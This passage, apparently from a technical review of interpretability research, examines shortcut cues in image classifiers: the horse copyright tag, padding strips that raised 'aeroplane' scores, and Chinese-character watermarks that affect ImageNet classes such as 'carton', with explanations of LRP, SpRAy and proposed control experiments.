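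Lapuschkin and colleagues connect this position bias most directly with "boat", where the classifier relied on water in the lower part of the photograph. In the heatmaps, boats below the horizon often counted against "boat" because they covered the water. So did a person blocking the water, although people appear in almost a third of the boat photographs. For "horse", the researchers say only that the division might have had the same effect.

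A comparison by Chatfield and colleagues suggests that the Fisher vector was not essential. They tested several ways of summarising SIFT descriptors on PASCAL VOC 2007, all with the same eight image areas. Even a histogram that counted how often each of 25,000 typical patches occurred reached an average precision of 76.33% on "horse", compared with 56.07% over all classes. The Fisher vector reached 78.84% on "horse" and 61.69% over all classes. All these classifiers received edge directions and rough positions, so any of them could have used the tag. But horses may also be an easy class, and these scores don't show whether that or the tag explains the high precision on "horse".

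### How relevance gets back to the pixels

To produce a heatmap for this classifier, LRP follows the same steps in reverse. It starts with the linear rule, which is simple to divide up. Each entry of the vector receives the amount it added to the score, plus an equal share of the constant:

R_d = w_d x_d + b / V

Here V is the number of entries. The next step divides each entry's relevance among the patches that produced it. If m_d(l) is what patch l contributed to entry d, the patch receives

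R_l = Σ_d ( m_d(l) / ( Σ_l′ m_d(l′) + ε ) ) R_d

The denominator sums the contributions of all the patches. Older classifiers of this type mostly counted patches, so the contributions were rarely negative. Contributions to a Fisher vector are differences from a mean and can nearly cancel, leaving a sum close to zero. The rule therefore adds a stabilising constant ε to the sum, or subtracts it if the sum is negative.

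The researchers set ε to 100, so the heatmap shows less of the evidence from entries with small sums. If the contributions to an entry sum to 900, the patches receive 900/1,000, or 90%, of its relevance. If they sum to 25, the patches receive only 25/125, or 20%, and the heatmap omits the rest. A bright corner therefore means that the tag's patches contributed to entries with large sums as well as to the score.

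The last step has to get from patches to pixels, and here LRP uses what Lapuschkin and colleagues call the *flat rule*. It gives every pixel in a patch the same share of the patch's relevance:

R_p = Σ_l R_l / area(l)

The sum runs over all patches that contain pixel p, and area(l) is the number of pixels in patch l. For example, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with a relevance of 2.56 adds 0.01 to each of its 256 pixels, whether they belong to a letter or to the grass behind it. In the original LRP paper, Bach and colleagues chose equal shares to avoid assuming any further structure within a patch. A SIFT descriptor combines the brightness changes of many pixels, so individual pixels have no obvious weights, unlike the inputs to a neural network.

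Overlapping patches blur the heatmap further. A new patch starts every 3 pixels, so a pixel well inside the photograph lies in nearly 400 patches, and about 90% of those also contain the pixel 3 places to its right. A stroke and the gap beside it therefore receive almost the same relevance, even if only the stroke's edges affected the score.

The heatmap can't separate the letters from their contrast or texture because each patch's relevance is a single number, summed over thousands of entries that describe different edge patterns. Summing loses track of which patterns raised the score, and the flat rule then spreads only the total over the patch.

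### A finer heatmap

Some of this detail can be recovered. In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) divided a patch's relevance among its descriptor's 80 numbers, then converted these shares back to the original 128 numbers. Each of the 128 belongs to a known bin, so they could spread each bin's total relevance over that bin alone. This increases the resolution within each patch 16-fold. For a photograph with a chair, the finer heatmap showed that the classifier mostly used the chair's structure, which had been hard to tell from the coarser one.

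Bach and colleagues don't discuss the horse tag, but their method could have shown more about it. The method calculates relevance separately for each of the eight edge directions in a bin before adding up the values. For the tag, these values would show whether the relevance came mainly from vertical strokes, horizontal strokes or both, but not how altering the strokes would change the score.

The same paper gives an example of the Fisher vector classifier responding to local patterns. In a picture of a dog in snow, it responded strongly to the dog's eyes but also to black pebbles that looked like eyes. The deep network responded to an arrangement resembling a dog's face, with a nose below the eyes. The Fisher vector classifier averages the patches within each area, so it can't check such an arrangement in detail or tell whether strokes in the corner form a line of text.

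### Why the pattern hypothesis fits better

The classifier is unlikely to respond to watermarks as such (the object hypothesis) because of how it is designed. Moving a tag changes which weights apply to it. Changing the style of the lettering changes the edge histograms, and no later step groups thin print with thick handwriting. The pattern hypothesis requires only that the classifier respond to certain edges in a certain part of the photograph, and the Fisher vector contains that kind of information.

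The argument is stronger for this classifier than for a deep network. A network's later layers can combine strokes into letters and letters into larger shapes, and can learn to treat different shapes alike. The Fisher vector classifier learns from the labels in only one step, which adds up weighted averages.

However, this doesn't mean that the classifier can respond only to crude properties such as the number of edges. Novotný, Larlus and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Fisher Vector*, point out that a linear rule on a Fisher vector can express quite complex preferences about individual patches. The reason is the squared term. For one of the 80 numbers, a patch contributes

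a · t + b · (t² − 1)

where a and b are now the weights of the two corresponding entries. With a = 2 and b = −1, the contribution is 1 at t = 0, rises to 2 at t = 1, and falls to 1 at t = 2 and −2 at t = 3. The classifier can thus favour a particular value instead of simply more or less of something. Across 80 numbers and 256 components, it could favour a fairly specific arrangement of edges, such as part of a particular letter. (This is only approximate, because the classifier takes square roots after averaging the patches.)

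Novotný and colleagues studied a related model that located objects in PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, using 64 components and a finer grid of areas. Within a single component, the highest-scoring patches differed between buses and motorbikes and between areas of the same object. The researchers also looked at the 36 highest-scoring patches for several combinations of class, component and area. All of these came from correctly detected objects, but it was very hard to tell which parts they showed, and the researchers describe them as fragments of parts. By analogy, the horse classifier may have learned to respond to fragments of letters that a person would not recognise as pieces of a copyright tag.

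The design is therefore compatible with at least two versions of the pattern hypothesis. The classifier may respond to any dense, fine strokes in the corner, or only to strokes like those in the tags from this one repository. Training did little to make it respond to other watermarks, but it may do so anyway if their strokes are similar. It could even come close to the object hypothesis by giving positive weights to many kinds of lettering in every area, although lettering in photographs without horses would make this less likely. The architecture rules out colour and word meaning and makes a dependence on position likely, but it doesn't show how strongly the score depends on position, stroke thickness or particular letter shapes.

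### Tests that would decide between them

Four changes to the tag would provide such measurements.

| Change to the tag | Object hypothesis | Pattern hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Same tag in another corner | Score stays high | Score falls |
| Other words in the same font | Score stays high | Score stays high unless particular letters matter |
| Scrambled strokes in the same place | Score falls | Score stays high unless particular letters matter |
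| Blurred but recognisable tag | Score stays high | Score falls |

In the first test, the score should usually fall further when the tag moves to the top of the photograph than when it moves across the bottom. A tag moved to the bottom-right corner still contributes to the bottom stripe and the whole photograph, so two of its three original sets of weights still apply. At the top, only the weights for the whole photograph still apply. Moving the tag a short distance within the same quadrant and stripe should make little difference if the background is similar.

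Replacing the tag with other words and replacing it with scrambled strokes are most informative when both tests are done. If the horse score stays high in both, the classifier responds to fine strokes in general. If it stays high with other words but not with scrambled strokes, the classifier responds to something printed letters have in common. If it falls in both, the classifier probably depends on the letters of the original tag. The scrambled strokes should match the letters in thickness, direction and spacing, and they should not be made by cutting up and rearranging the tag, which would add new edges.

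Blurring reduces contrast as well as sharpness, so a researcher should compare the blurred tag with one that is equally faint but still sharp. Changing the tag's colour but not its brightness would be a useful check on the editing, because the score can't change unless the edit also alters something else.

The original papers report removing and inserting the tag, but not any of these four tests. Later researchers changed the script of watermarks, but they were testing deep networks rather than the horse classifier.

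The tests could be run on a rebuilt classifier instead of the original trained model. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the classifier is easy to rebuild with the public toolkit, and the photographs are also public. A rebuilt version may not behave exactly like the original. Chatfield and colleagues obtained an average precision of 61.69% with this design, compared with 59.99% in the horse study. A researcher would therefore first have to repeat the removal test to confirm that the new classifier also depends on the tag.

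## Uniform image borders and the class "aeroplane"

Lapuschkin and colleagues varied another cue, which they found in the deep network from the same study, but they did not vary the horse tag in these ways. This network had ignored the tag, but its score for "aeroplane" rose when a picture had smooth strips along the top and bottom. The researchers had introduced many of those strips themselves when they prepared the photographs.

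### How the strips got into the pictures

The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers extended each shrunken photograph to 256 by 256 pixels before cropping it to 227 by 227. They filled the added area by repeating the pixels at the photograph's edge, a form of *padding*.

For example, a 4:3 landscape photograph shrinks to 256 by 192 pixels, which leaves 64 rows to fill. If half of them go above the photograph and half below, a central crop removes 14 or 15 rows of padding from each end and keeps the other 17 or 18. Padding then makes up about 15% of the height of the network's input.

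Each added row is a copy of the photograph's outermost row. This produces vertical stripes next to a hedge or a crowd, and a plain blue strip next to clear sky. The strip is even smoother than the sky because its colour doesn't change from top to bottom. Nearly all the photographs had padding, so its presence could not help the network tell the classes apart, but its contents could, because the padding in the aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue.

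For training, the researchers cut five squares from each padded photograph, one at the centre and one at each corner, and added a mirror image of each square. This produced 115,300 training pictures, in which the strips varied in thickness. In the example above, a square from an upper corner has 32 padded rows at the top but only 3 at the bottom. Training went through the whole set about 33 times, so the network had many chances to associate plain strips with aeroplanes.

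### What people missed in the heatmaps

"Aeroplane" was the network's second-best class, with an average precision of 88.08%, so its score gave no reason for suspicion. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the strips. In the aeroplane heatmaps, relevance was generally concentrated on the body of the plane, where a person would expect it.

They found the strips only with SpRAy, which groups heatmaps by where their relevance falls. "Aeroplane" ranked third by second eigenvalue, but it stood out because several of its smallest eigenvalues were separated by large gaps. For most classes, the eigenvalues rose in roughly even steps after the first jump.

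One small group showed planes against blue sky, with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image. When the researchers clustered the photographs instead of the relevance maps, they also got a group of planes in clear sky, separate from planes on runways and in front of airport buildings. But this clustering grouped the photographs only by how they looked, so it did not reveal that the edges mattered.

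The case suggests why looking at heatmaps one by one can miss a visible cue. A bright strip beside a bright aeroplane is easy to dismiss as a flaw in one heatmap, but much harder to dismiss when a whole group of heatmaps has it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues called the finding a "border artefact". The name was reasonable at this stage, since both the relevance and the padding were at the border. But the heatmaps could not show whether the network responded to the padding's presence, smoothness, colour or position.

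### Six ways to make a photograph square

To find out, Lapuschkin and colleagues kept the network unchanged and varied only how they made the test photographs square. They compared six methods and measured the average change in the "aeroplane" score relative to the original method, which copied the border. They show the averages in bar charts and describe the order of the effects in the text, without figures for their size. The results for photographs of aeroplanes were as follows.

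| Method | What is at the edge of the picture | Average "aeroplane" score |
|---|---|---|
| Copied border | Repeated edge pixels | Highest |
| Sky-blue fill | One shade of blue, taken from a test photograph | Lower than with copied border |
| Central crop | The photograph itself, with its longer side cut down | Lower than with sky blue |
| Random constant colour | One random colour for each photograph | Considerably lower than with sky blue |
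| Random noise | Pixels with random values | Lowest |
| Mirrored content | A reflection of the nearby part of the photograph | Between copied border and random noise |

Comparisons between the three artificial fills are the most informative because the fills cover the same area and leave the photograph intact. Random noise lowered the score more than a random constant colour did, though both are equally foreign to the photograph, so the network responded to the smoothness of the strips. Colour mattered as well, because a random colour lowered the score considerably more than sky blue, which is equally smooth.

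The heatmaps provide some evidence against another explanation for the lower scores, that the network had never been trained on pictures with such noise. With noise at the edges, the scores dropped sharply and the relevance there disappeared, but the relevance on the photograph in the middle stayed almost the same. If the noise had disrupted the network's processing in general, the middle of the heatmap should have changed too.

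In the two aeroplane photographs that the researchers discuss individually, sky-blue fill raised the score slightly. It also strengthened the relevance at the border, or produced it where there had been none, even though the blue did not match the photograph's sky. The average score with blue fill was still lower than with copied borders, possibly because a copied border continues the colour of the photograph, while a fixed shade of blue usually leaves a visible seam.

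The results for cropping and mirroring are harder to interpret because both change more than the strips. A central crop enlarges the image and removes a quarter of the width of a 4:3 landscape photograph, possibly including the plane's nose and tail. Mirroring can repeat clouds or buildings, but above a plane in a clear sky it only adds more clear sky. The researchers averaged over all the aeroplane photographs, many of which show planes on the ground. Separate averages for planes in the air would have shown whether mirrored sky works as well as a copied border.

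### Adding sky to photographs without aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues also used the same six methods as an insertion test, applying them to all the test photographs without an aeroplane and again measuring the "aeroplane" score. Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the score relative to copied borders. A constant colour raised it by a comparatively large amount, but only if the colour was suitable. The heatmaps showed positive relevance on the added strips, while parts of the objects in the photographs counted against "aeroplane".

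This rise is stronger evidence than the falls, because general damage to a picture is unlikely to raise the score for "aeroplane" in particular when the added strips resemble sky.

However, a higher "aeroplane" score does not always produce a wrong label. The network has a separate output for each class, and the "aeroplane" score can rise a long way from a very low value without reaching the level at which the network detects an aeroplane. The researchers don't report how many photographs reached that level. They warn that the network might often produce false alarms if someone connected it to a camera pointed at the sky, but they did not test this.

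They also divided these photographs into about 3,800 in landscape format, which need padding above and below, and about 900 in portrait format, which need it at the sides. Constant-colour padding raised the "aeroplane" score more in the landscape group. This matches the original heatmaps, in which the top and bottom edges had strong relevance and the left and right edges only a little.

Lapuschkin and colleagues explain the difference by how people photograph planes. Tilting the camera up to follow a plane usually leaves roofs and trees out of the picture. Smooth blue along the bottom edge is therefore a good sign of something in the air, since most other photographs have ground there.

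Padding is another possible explanation. If most of the aeroplane photographs used in training were in landscape format, their padding was nearly always above and below, and the network had few examples of plain strips at the sides to learn from. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. It also uses two different sets of photographs, and the portrait ones may contain more people or tall buildings. A better test would cut the same photographs to squares, shrink them, and add strips of equal size either above and below or at the sides.

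The network can respond differently to the same strip in different places. Its early layers apply the same filters across the whole picture, but its last layers are *fully connected*, with separate weights for each location. Smooth blue at the bottom can therefore count for more than smooth blue at the side.

Many networks also add a margin of zeros to the intermediate results inside their layers, and this second kind of padding may affect how they process the edges of an image. *Mind the Pad* (2020) reports that these zeros leave lines near the edges of a network's internal maps and can create blind spots. When the researchers replaced the zeros with mirrored values, a traffic-light detector found lights in places where it had previously missed them. In the aeroplane experiment, the padding inside the network was the same under all six methods, so it can't by itself explain why their scores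 differed, but it could have influenced how strongly the network responded to strips at the edge.

### Why "border" was the wrong name

The effect of padding depended on what filled the strip and which sides it was on. If the network had responded to borders as such, every kind of padding, including noise, should have had a similar effect. The cue is better described as smooth, sky-like colour at the top and bottom of the image. The researchers first noticed it in the borders because padding had produced an especially pure version of it there.

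How to fix the network depends on whether its cue is the padding itself or smooth blue at the top and bottom of the image. Cropping the photographs instead of padding them would remove the first cue, but every photograph of a plane in a clear sky would still contain the second. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest adapting both the preprocessing and the training data, which would be necessary if the cue is smooth blue. The Fisher vector classifier, which received its photographs without padding, also counted plain sky in the upper part of the picture as evidence for "aeroplane", so a model could learn to use sky from the photographs alone.

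But the experiment doesn't show how strongly the network responds to real sky. Padding is smoother than any photographed sky, which has grain and usually becomes paler towards the horizon. In the heatmaps of planes against clear sky, the real sky at the left and right edges received little relevance. This may be because of its position or because it wasn't smooth enough. Square photographs of empty sky, which need no padding, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

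With both constant-colour fills, the network also reacted strongly where the added strip met a plain area of the photograph, which doesn't fit the new description very well. Part of the response may therefore be to a straight edge between two plain areas. A copied border has no such edge, so the edge can't explain the original heatmaps, but it may have contributed to the rise in the insertion test. A fill that fades gradually into the photograph would show how much of the effect came from the edge.

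These results clearly favour the pattern hypothesis over the object hypothesis. If the network were recognising a "border" as an object, that would not explain why noise and sky blue had such different effects. A flat blue strip beside a photograph of something else was enough to raise the score, even though it shares only a few properties with a real sky, which counts against the explanation that the network had learned to recognise sky.

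### How much the network depended on the strips

Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the artefact occurred consistently but that the network did not mainly depend on it to recognise aeroplanes. They base this on the ratio μ, which compares the average relevance per pixel outside and inside the boxes drawn around the objects. According to Bach and colleagues, "aeroplane" was among the classes for which the network used the least context.

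The qualification is probably right, but μ is weak support for it. An aeroplane has long wings and a thin body, so a rectangle around it also contains a lot of sky, and any relevance on that sky counts as relevance on the object. The ratio also compares averages instead of totals. If μ is 0.25 and a third of the pixels with positive relevance are inside the box, a pixel outside has on average only a quarter as much relevance as one inside, but there are twice as many outside, so a third of the positive relevance is outside the box. As with the horse tag, strong relevance in a small group of photographs would also hardly change the average for the class.

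The brightness of the strips is no better a measure of dependence. For the deep network, the researchers used a version of LRP that separates evidence for and against the label, then multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −1. If a unit has relevance 2 and its inputs contributed 3 and −1, the basic proportional rule passes back 3 and −1, while this version passes back 4 and −2. Both pairs add up to 2, but the second makes each input look more important.

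The photographs and the noise test provide better support. Only a small group of heatmaps had strong relevance on the strips, and many of the aeroplane photographs were taken on the ground, where the lower strip would often have copied tarmac or grass. Replacing the strips with noise left the relevance on the plane almost unchanged, so the network could still use evidence from the plane. The sharp fall in the score doesn't contradict this, because a high score can fall a long way and still be high enough to detect an aeroplane.

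The researchers could have measured the dependence directly by calculating average precision under each of the six methods. Average precision depends only on how the photographs rank, so it may have changed less than the scores did. Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the "aeroplane" score for photographs with and without aeroplanes, which could leave much of the ranking intact. Sky-blue fill, on average, lowered the score for photographs with aeroplanes and raised it for the others, which brought the two groups closer together. Noise had the largest effect on the scores of aeroplane photographs, but it may have harmed the ranking less than sky-blue fill did.

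## Chinese-character watermarks and the ImageNet class "carton"

Many networks trained on ImageNet respond strongly to Chinese characters laid over a picture. The best-known case is the class "carton", where some of the training pictures have a faint line of them across the middle. Bach and colleagues had concluded that deep networks trained on many tasks rely more on natural image features than on "copyright text", because a deep network did not rely on the source tag on horse photographs. ImageNet networks are a good test of this claim because they learn 1,000 classes from about 1.3 million photographs. Their response to the characters shows that the claim does not hold as a general rule, though it may still describe the network in the horse study.

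### Ranking 1,000 classes by their heatmaps

SpRAy sorts a class's heatmaps into groups, but a person has to inspect the eigenvalues of each class, which is manageable for 20 classes but tedious for 1,000. In *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019) therefore added a score that ranks classes by how sharply their heatmaps separate into groups. They revised the preprint in 2020 and published it in a journal in 2022.

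The researchers applied LRP to a standard VGG-16 network and computed a heatmap for each training picture, about 1,300 per class. They kept the heatmaps at full size, 224 by 224 pixels, and linked each one to its 10 nearest neighbours. As in the original SpRAy, they computed eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. The first 32 eigenvectors give each heatmap 32 coordinates, which place heatmaps with many links between them close together.

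A standard clustering algorithm divided these points into k groups, for every k from 2 to 30. For each division, the researchers looked for the direction v along which the groups are furthest apart relative to their own spread, which is the direction that maximises

J(v) = (vᵀ S_b v) / (vᵀ S_w v)

S_b measures how far the group means lie from the overall mean, and S_w measures how far the points lie from their own group's mean. Suppose one group has points at 0 and 2 and another has points at 10 and 12. The group means are 1 and 11 and the overall mean is 6, so the numerator is 25 + 25 = 50. Each of the four points is 1 away from its group's mean, so the denominator is 4 and the ratio is 12.5. If the second group were at 3 and 5, the ratio would be only about 1.1. The *separability score* τ of a class is the average of the best ratio over all values of k.

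"Laptop" had the highest score, 4.77, because many of its pictures show a computer-drawn laptop lid in exactly the same pose. "Stethoscope" came next with 1.28, and "sliding door" was last with 0.41. "Carton" is not among the seven top-ranked classes the preprint lists.

The score favours marks that stay in one place, because it compares heatmaps pixel by pixel. Anders and colleagues also tried a distance that compares the shape of the relevance regardless of its position or rotation. This grouped pictures of ring-necked snakes by the head and bright collar, for example, but most groups were hard to interpret, so they returned to the simpler pixel-by-pixel comparison.

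To check the ranking, the researchers looked through the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged by eye whether each contained a suspicious artefact. Among the top 20, a higher score predicted an artefact well. In the other two groups it did hardly better than chance, and some classes near the bottom also had artefacts. The researchers acknowledge that their judgement was subjective. It was also based only on the images, and a visible artefact may have no effect on the network.

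In a test with planted cues, Anders and colleagues tinted some of the training images of handwritten digits and later tinted every test image. For most digits with a high score, the network often mistook tinted images of other digits for that digit. But it also often mistook them for an 8, which had a score near zero, and rarely for a 1, which had a high score. The score can therefore help researchers choose which classes to look at first, but it doesn't measure how much a network depends on a cue.

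### Which artefacts changed the output

The groups of heatmaps revealed several kinds of artefact. "Stethoscope" pictures had strips along the top and bottom, like the padding in the aeroplane case, but these were part of the original pictures. "Mountain bike" pictures had a grey border, and "garbage truck" pictures had a yellow watermark in the bottom-left corner. Some pictures of "stole", a kind of shawl, had rounded corners, and others showed the garment on a mannequin with a wooden head. "Jigsaw puzzle" pictures included ordinary photographs overlaid with one of three digital patterns of puzzle pieces.

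Anders and colleagues tested some of these artefacts by inserting and removing them. They added each one to 2,000 pictures of other classes (only 10 for the mannequin head, which they had to place by hand) and recorded both the probability the network assigned to the artefact's class and that class's rank among the 1,000 outputs. They also painted over each artefact in 10 to 44 validation pictures of its own class.

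| Artefact and class | Insertion: change in probability | Insertion: places gained in rank | Removal: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded corners, "stole" | +0.0004 | 58 | −0.18 |
| Mannequin head, "stole" | +0.008 | 106 | −0.37 |
| Pattern 1, "jigsaw puzzle" | +0.02 | 221 | −0.01 |
| Pattern 2, "jigsaw puzzle" | +0.84 | 356 | −0.92 |
| Pattern 3, "jigsaw puzzle" | +0.95 | 356 | −0.93 |
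| Grey border, "mountain bike" | +0.0001 | −101 | +0.02 |

Two of the jigsaw patterns almost determined the output, but it is debatable whether they are artefacts, since a finished jigsaw looks roughly like a photograph divided into interlocking pieces.

The rounded corners had a much smaller effect. Adding them to other pictures moved "stole" up 58 places but barely raised its probability, so they could rarely have changed a label. Removing them from pictures of stoles lowered the probability by 0.18 on average, which suggests that the corners mattered mainly when the picture already contained other evidence. The 0.18 average comes from only 10 pictures, and according to the revised paper, the pictures with rounded corners all show the same person wearing the same blue stole.

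The grey border had high relevance in the heatmaps, but adding it moved "mountain bike" down by 101 places, and removing it left the probability almost unchanged. Anders and colleagues point out that other classes, such as "espresso maker" and "guillotine", contain similar borders, so adding the border may have raised those classes instead. Removing it probably had little effect because a picture of a mountain bike usually contains enough other evidence. The heatmaps alone would have suggested a shortcut that the network hardly needed.

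The evidence for the yellow watermark is also weak. In a network fine-tuned on "garbage truck" and four other classes, adding the mark to every validation picture lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 96.4%, a difference of four or five pictures out of 250. The mark again had only a slight effect in the revised paper, which surprised the researchers.

### Two watermarks on the same cartons

"Carton" pictures often carry both the barely visible line of Chinese characters in the centre and a small orange "alibaba" mark, named after the Chinese online marketplace, in the bottom-right corner. In the preprint, Anders and colleagues show heatmaps with relevance on both marks for VGG-16, the similar VGG-19 and the quite different DenseNet-121.

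The central mark is harder to examine with a heatmap than the horse tag because it lies on top of the box. Relevance in the middle of the picture could belong to the characters, the cardboard or both. The ratio μ from the horse study would count all of it as relevance on the object.

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) address this kind of overlap in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. They insert a step into the network that splits one layer's activity into several perpendicular parts and immediately adds them together again. The output stays the same, but LRP can now pass relevance back through one part at a time. An algorithm chooses the parts so that each captures a different pattern relevant to the class. For "basketball", this produced four heatmaps, which showed the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

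In the revised paper, Anders and colleagues tested the two carton marks separately by adding each to every validation picture from 100 ImageNet classes. With the Chinese characters, an ordinary network was clearly less accurate than one trained to ignore the mark. With the alibaba mark, both networks lost little accuracy, and their accuracy did not visibly differ.

The researchers suggest two reasons why the corner mark mattered so little. It appears in many classes, so it is a poor sign of any one of them, and cropping may have removed it from most of the training pictures. A common procedure shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. A 4:3 landscape photograph then loses 16 rows each at the top and bottom and about 58 columns at each side, enough to remove most small marks in a corner. The corner mark did have relevance in the heatmaps, so it must still have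 been in the pictures Anders and colleagues used to compute them. But a network that rarely received the mark in training had little opportunity to learn from it.

The insertion test is good evidence that the Chinese characters affected the network, but it doesn't show how much "carton" depended on them. The test measured accuracy over all 100 classes, and a shift towards the label "carton" would be more specific evidence. The comparison network had also been trained on pictures with the characters added, which might have made it better at classifying partly covered objects in general. The removal tests covered "stole", "jigsaw puzzle" and "mountain bike" but not "carton", so they don't show how many cartons the network would have missed without the characters.

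### Units that respond to Chinese characters

A different approach is to look for the cue inside the network instead of in its heatmaps. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) examined the last layer before the class outputs in ResNet-18, another standard ImageNet network. This layer has 512 units, and each class output is a weighted sum of their values. For each unit, the researchers generated artificial pictures that made it respond as strongly as possible. They then compared the units by their responses to one another's pictures and looked for units that differed from most of the others.

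The artificial pictures for one of these outliers, unit 154, contained shapes resembling Chinese characters. The researchers tested the unit on ordinary photographs with and without random Chinese characters added. It separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.94, the highest in the layer, and several units close to it also scored well. The network most often labeled the artificial pictures for this group of units "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom".

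They also compared the class outputs in the same way and found that "broom" and "safe" were unexpectedly similar. The real photographs that strongly activated both outputs had watermarks in common. This was an early sign that the problem extended beyond "carton".

In DenseNet-121, unit 768 responded to Chinese characters and unit 427 to Latin ones. Both still did so after the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on chest X-rays. For unit 427, the AUROC for detecting Latin text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. The test did not measure whether text on an X-ray changed any diagnosis, so the researchers go somewhat beyond the result when they conclude that the Clever Hans effect persisted. Text might change a diagnosis, since X-rays often carry printed letters and numbers.

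### Random strings in four scripts

*Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) extended this test to every class output of 20 ImageNet networks. The researchers took 1,000 sample images from ImageNet and left out two that already had Chinese watermarks. They then made four copies of each of the remaining 998 images, one each with random strings of Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits.

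Each string had seven symbols. For the three scripts, the researchers drew them from the 20 most frequent characters, and for numbers they used all ten digits. The images measured 224 by 224 pixels and the font size was always 30. They placed each string at a random position where the whole string was visible.

For each class output and each late-layer unit, the researchers computed the AUROC, A, for telling watermarked images from the originals. Values below 0.5 are informative too, because they show that the watermark lowers the output. To treat both directions alike, the researchers defined

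d = max(A, 1 − A)

A unit with A = 0.05 therefore has d = 0.95, the same as a unit with A = 0.95.

This measure requires a large effect, because it compares images of many different things. The "broom" output varies a great deal between a picture of a kitchen and a picture of a shark, with or without a watermark. Suppose an output follows a bell curve with standard deviation s over the original images, and the watermark raises it by the same amount Δ in every image. Then

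A = Φ( Δ / (√2 · s) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rise of 0.2 s gives an AUROC of only 0.56, even though the watermark affects every image. A rise of s gives 0.76, and it takes a rise of about 2.3 s to reach 0.95. A low AUROC is therefore compatible with a small but consistent effect, which a comparison of each image with its own watermarked copy would reveal. A high AUROC means that the watermark changes the output by more than most differences between photographs do.

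The five classes that responded most to the Chinese strings had much higher average AUROCs than the top five for any other script. Besides "carton", the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". For the other scripts, the most responsive classes were ones like "web site" and "book jacket", where a response to writing makes sense.

This difference is useful because cartons and monitors often have writing on them. Even without watermarks, a network could learn to connect "carton" with Chinese characters from the printing on real boxes. That explanation is much less plausible for brooms, aprons and safes. The shared watermarks on the broom and safe pictures in *DORA* also suggest that the network learned the connection from them. An online marketplace would sell all of these goods, so many of the photographs may come from sellers who marked their pictures in the same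 way.

Nearly all 20 networks, which ranged from AlexNet to ViT and BEiT with their newer transformer design, had class outputs sensitive to Chinese strings. GoogLeNet had the most, with up to 285 of its 1,000 classes. Late-layer units showed the same tendency, and DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each had several units with d above 0.95. AlexNet is closely related to the ImageNet network that Bach and colleagues fine-tuned for the horse study.

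An output can rise a lot without becoming the highest, so the count of 285 doesn't mean that a Chinese watermark makes the classifier predict 285 different classes. Part of the rise may also be common to many outputs. Adding the same amount to all 1,000 outputs would raise every AUROC but leave the labels and probabilities unchanged. A common shift can't explain the whole result, because some outputs rose much more than others and some fell. Subtracting each image's average over all the outputs before computing the AUROC would remove this shift.

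Bykov and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may explain why adding a Chinese watermark to every ImageNet validation image lowers networks' accuracy. Their own experiment measured outputs, so it shows which classes' outputs a watermark raises but not how often it changes the predicted label.

### Classes that respond to the absence of the characters

Some outputs had an AUROC well below 0.5 for Chinese strings, so they were usually lower when the characters were present. The effect was far weaker for the other scripts. Bykov and colleagues say these classes can detect the absence of the watermark and note that nobody had reported this before.

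The way networks are trained could explain this. For each training picture, the algorithm raises the output of the correct class and lowers the others, especially those that are too high. When the picture shows a carton with Chinese characters across it, the network can therefore also learn to treat the characters as evidence against other classes. If so, the units that raise "carton" also lower the other outputs through negative weights, and the network has no separate detector for clean pictures.

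The watermark may thus harm a class even if none of that class's training pictures carry it. Retraining the network without the watermarked pictures from the most responsive classes could also test the explanation. If it is right, both the positive and negative responses should weaken.

### Strokes or characters

The random strings rule out the narrowest explanation, that the networks had memorised one seller's name or logo. A unit that recognised only a single character could not have produced the highest scores either. If the researchers drew the seven characters independently from a set of 20, any given character appears in about 30% of the strings:

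1 − (19/20)⁷ ≈ 0.30

A unit that responded perfectly to these strings and not at all to the rest would rank the 30% above all the original images and do no better than chance on the other 70%. Its AUROC would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. By the same calculation, a unit would have to respond to at least six of the 20 characters to exceed 0.95. The best units therefore respond to something that several common characters share.

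The random positions are only limited evidence against a dependence on one exact place. Chinese characters are about as wide as they are high, so if the strings were horizontal and the font size was in pixels, seven characters took up about 210 of the image's 224 pixels of width. They could move only about 14 pixels sideways but nearly 200 pixels up or down. The original watermark on the cartons is in the centre, so the response at other heights is still informative.

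Comparing the scripts rules out the broadest version of the object hypothesis, in which the network responds to any watermark. Strings of Latin letters or digits look just as much like watermarks to a person, but they affected these classes much less. If the networks were reacting only to unfamiliar writing, Hindi strings should have affected them too, since Hindi is probably rare in ImageNet.

However, Latin letters are roughly half as wide as Chinese characters at the same font size, so the Chinese strings covered about twice as much of the image. Many Chinese characters also have more strokes in the same height. A network that responded to a wide band of dense, fine strokes would favour Chinese text over Latin text without distinguishing one character from another.

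One VGG-16 filter provides some evidence for such a response. Achtibat and colleagues traced it to the watermark on a safe, but it also responds to whiskers and spider webs, so it is at least partly a stroke detector. However, a class output combines many filters, which together could respond much more selectively than any one of them.

Bykov and colleagues don't report a control using strokes that aren't writing, so their results don't settle whether the networks respond to stroke density or to the characters themselves. Turning the Chinese strings upside down could test this, because it would keep the number, thickness and contrast of the strokes and the area they cover, but make most characters unfamiliar. If the "broom" output rose just as much, the characters themselves would hardly matter. Mirroring the strings would be a weaker test, because developers commonly flip training images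 from left to right, so the networks may also have learned from mirrored watermarks.

String size also needs a control. Halving the font size of the Chinese strings would make them about as wide as the Latin ones. If their effect then fell to the level of the Latin strings, area would probably explain much of the difference, although the strokes might also have become too fine for the network to detect. Enlarging the Latin strings to the width of the Chinese ones would help distinguish between these explanations.

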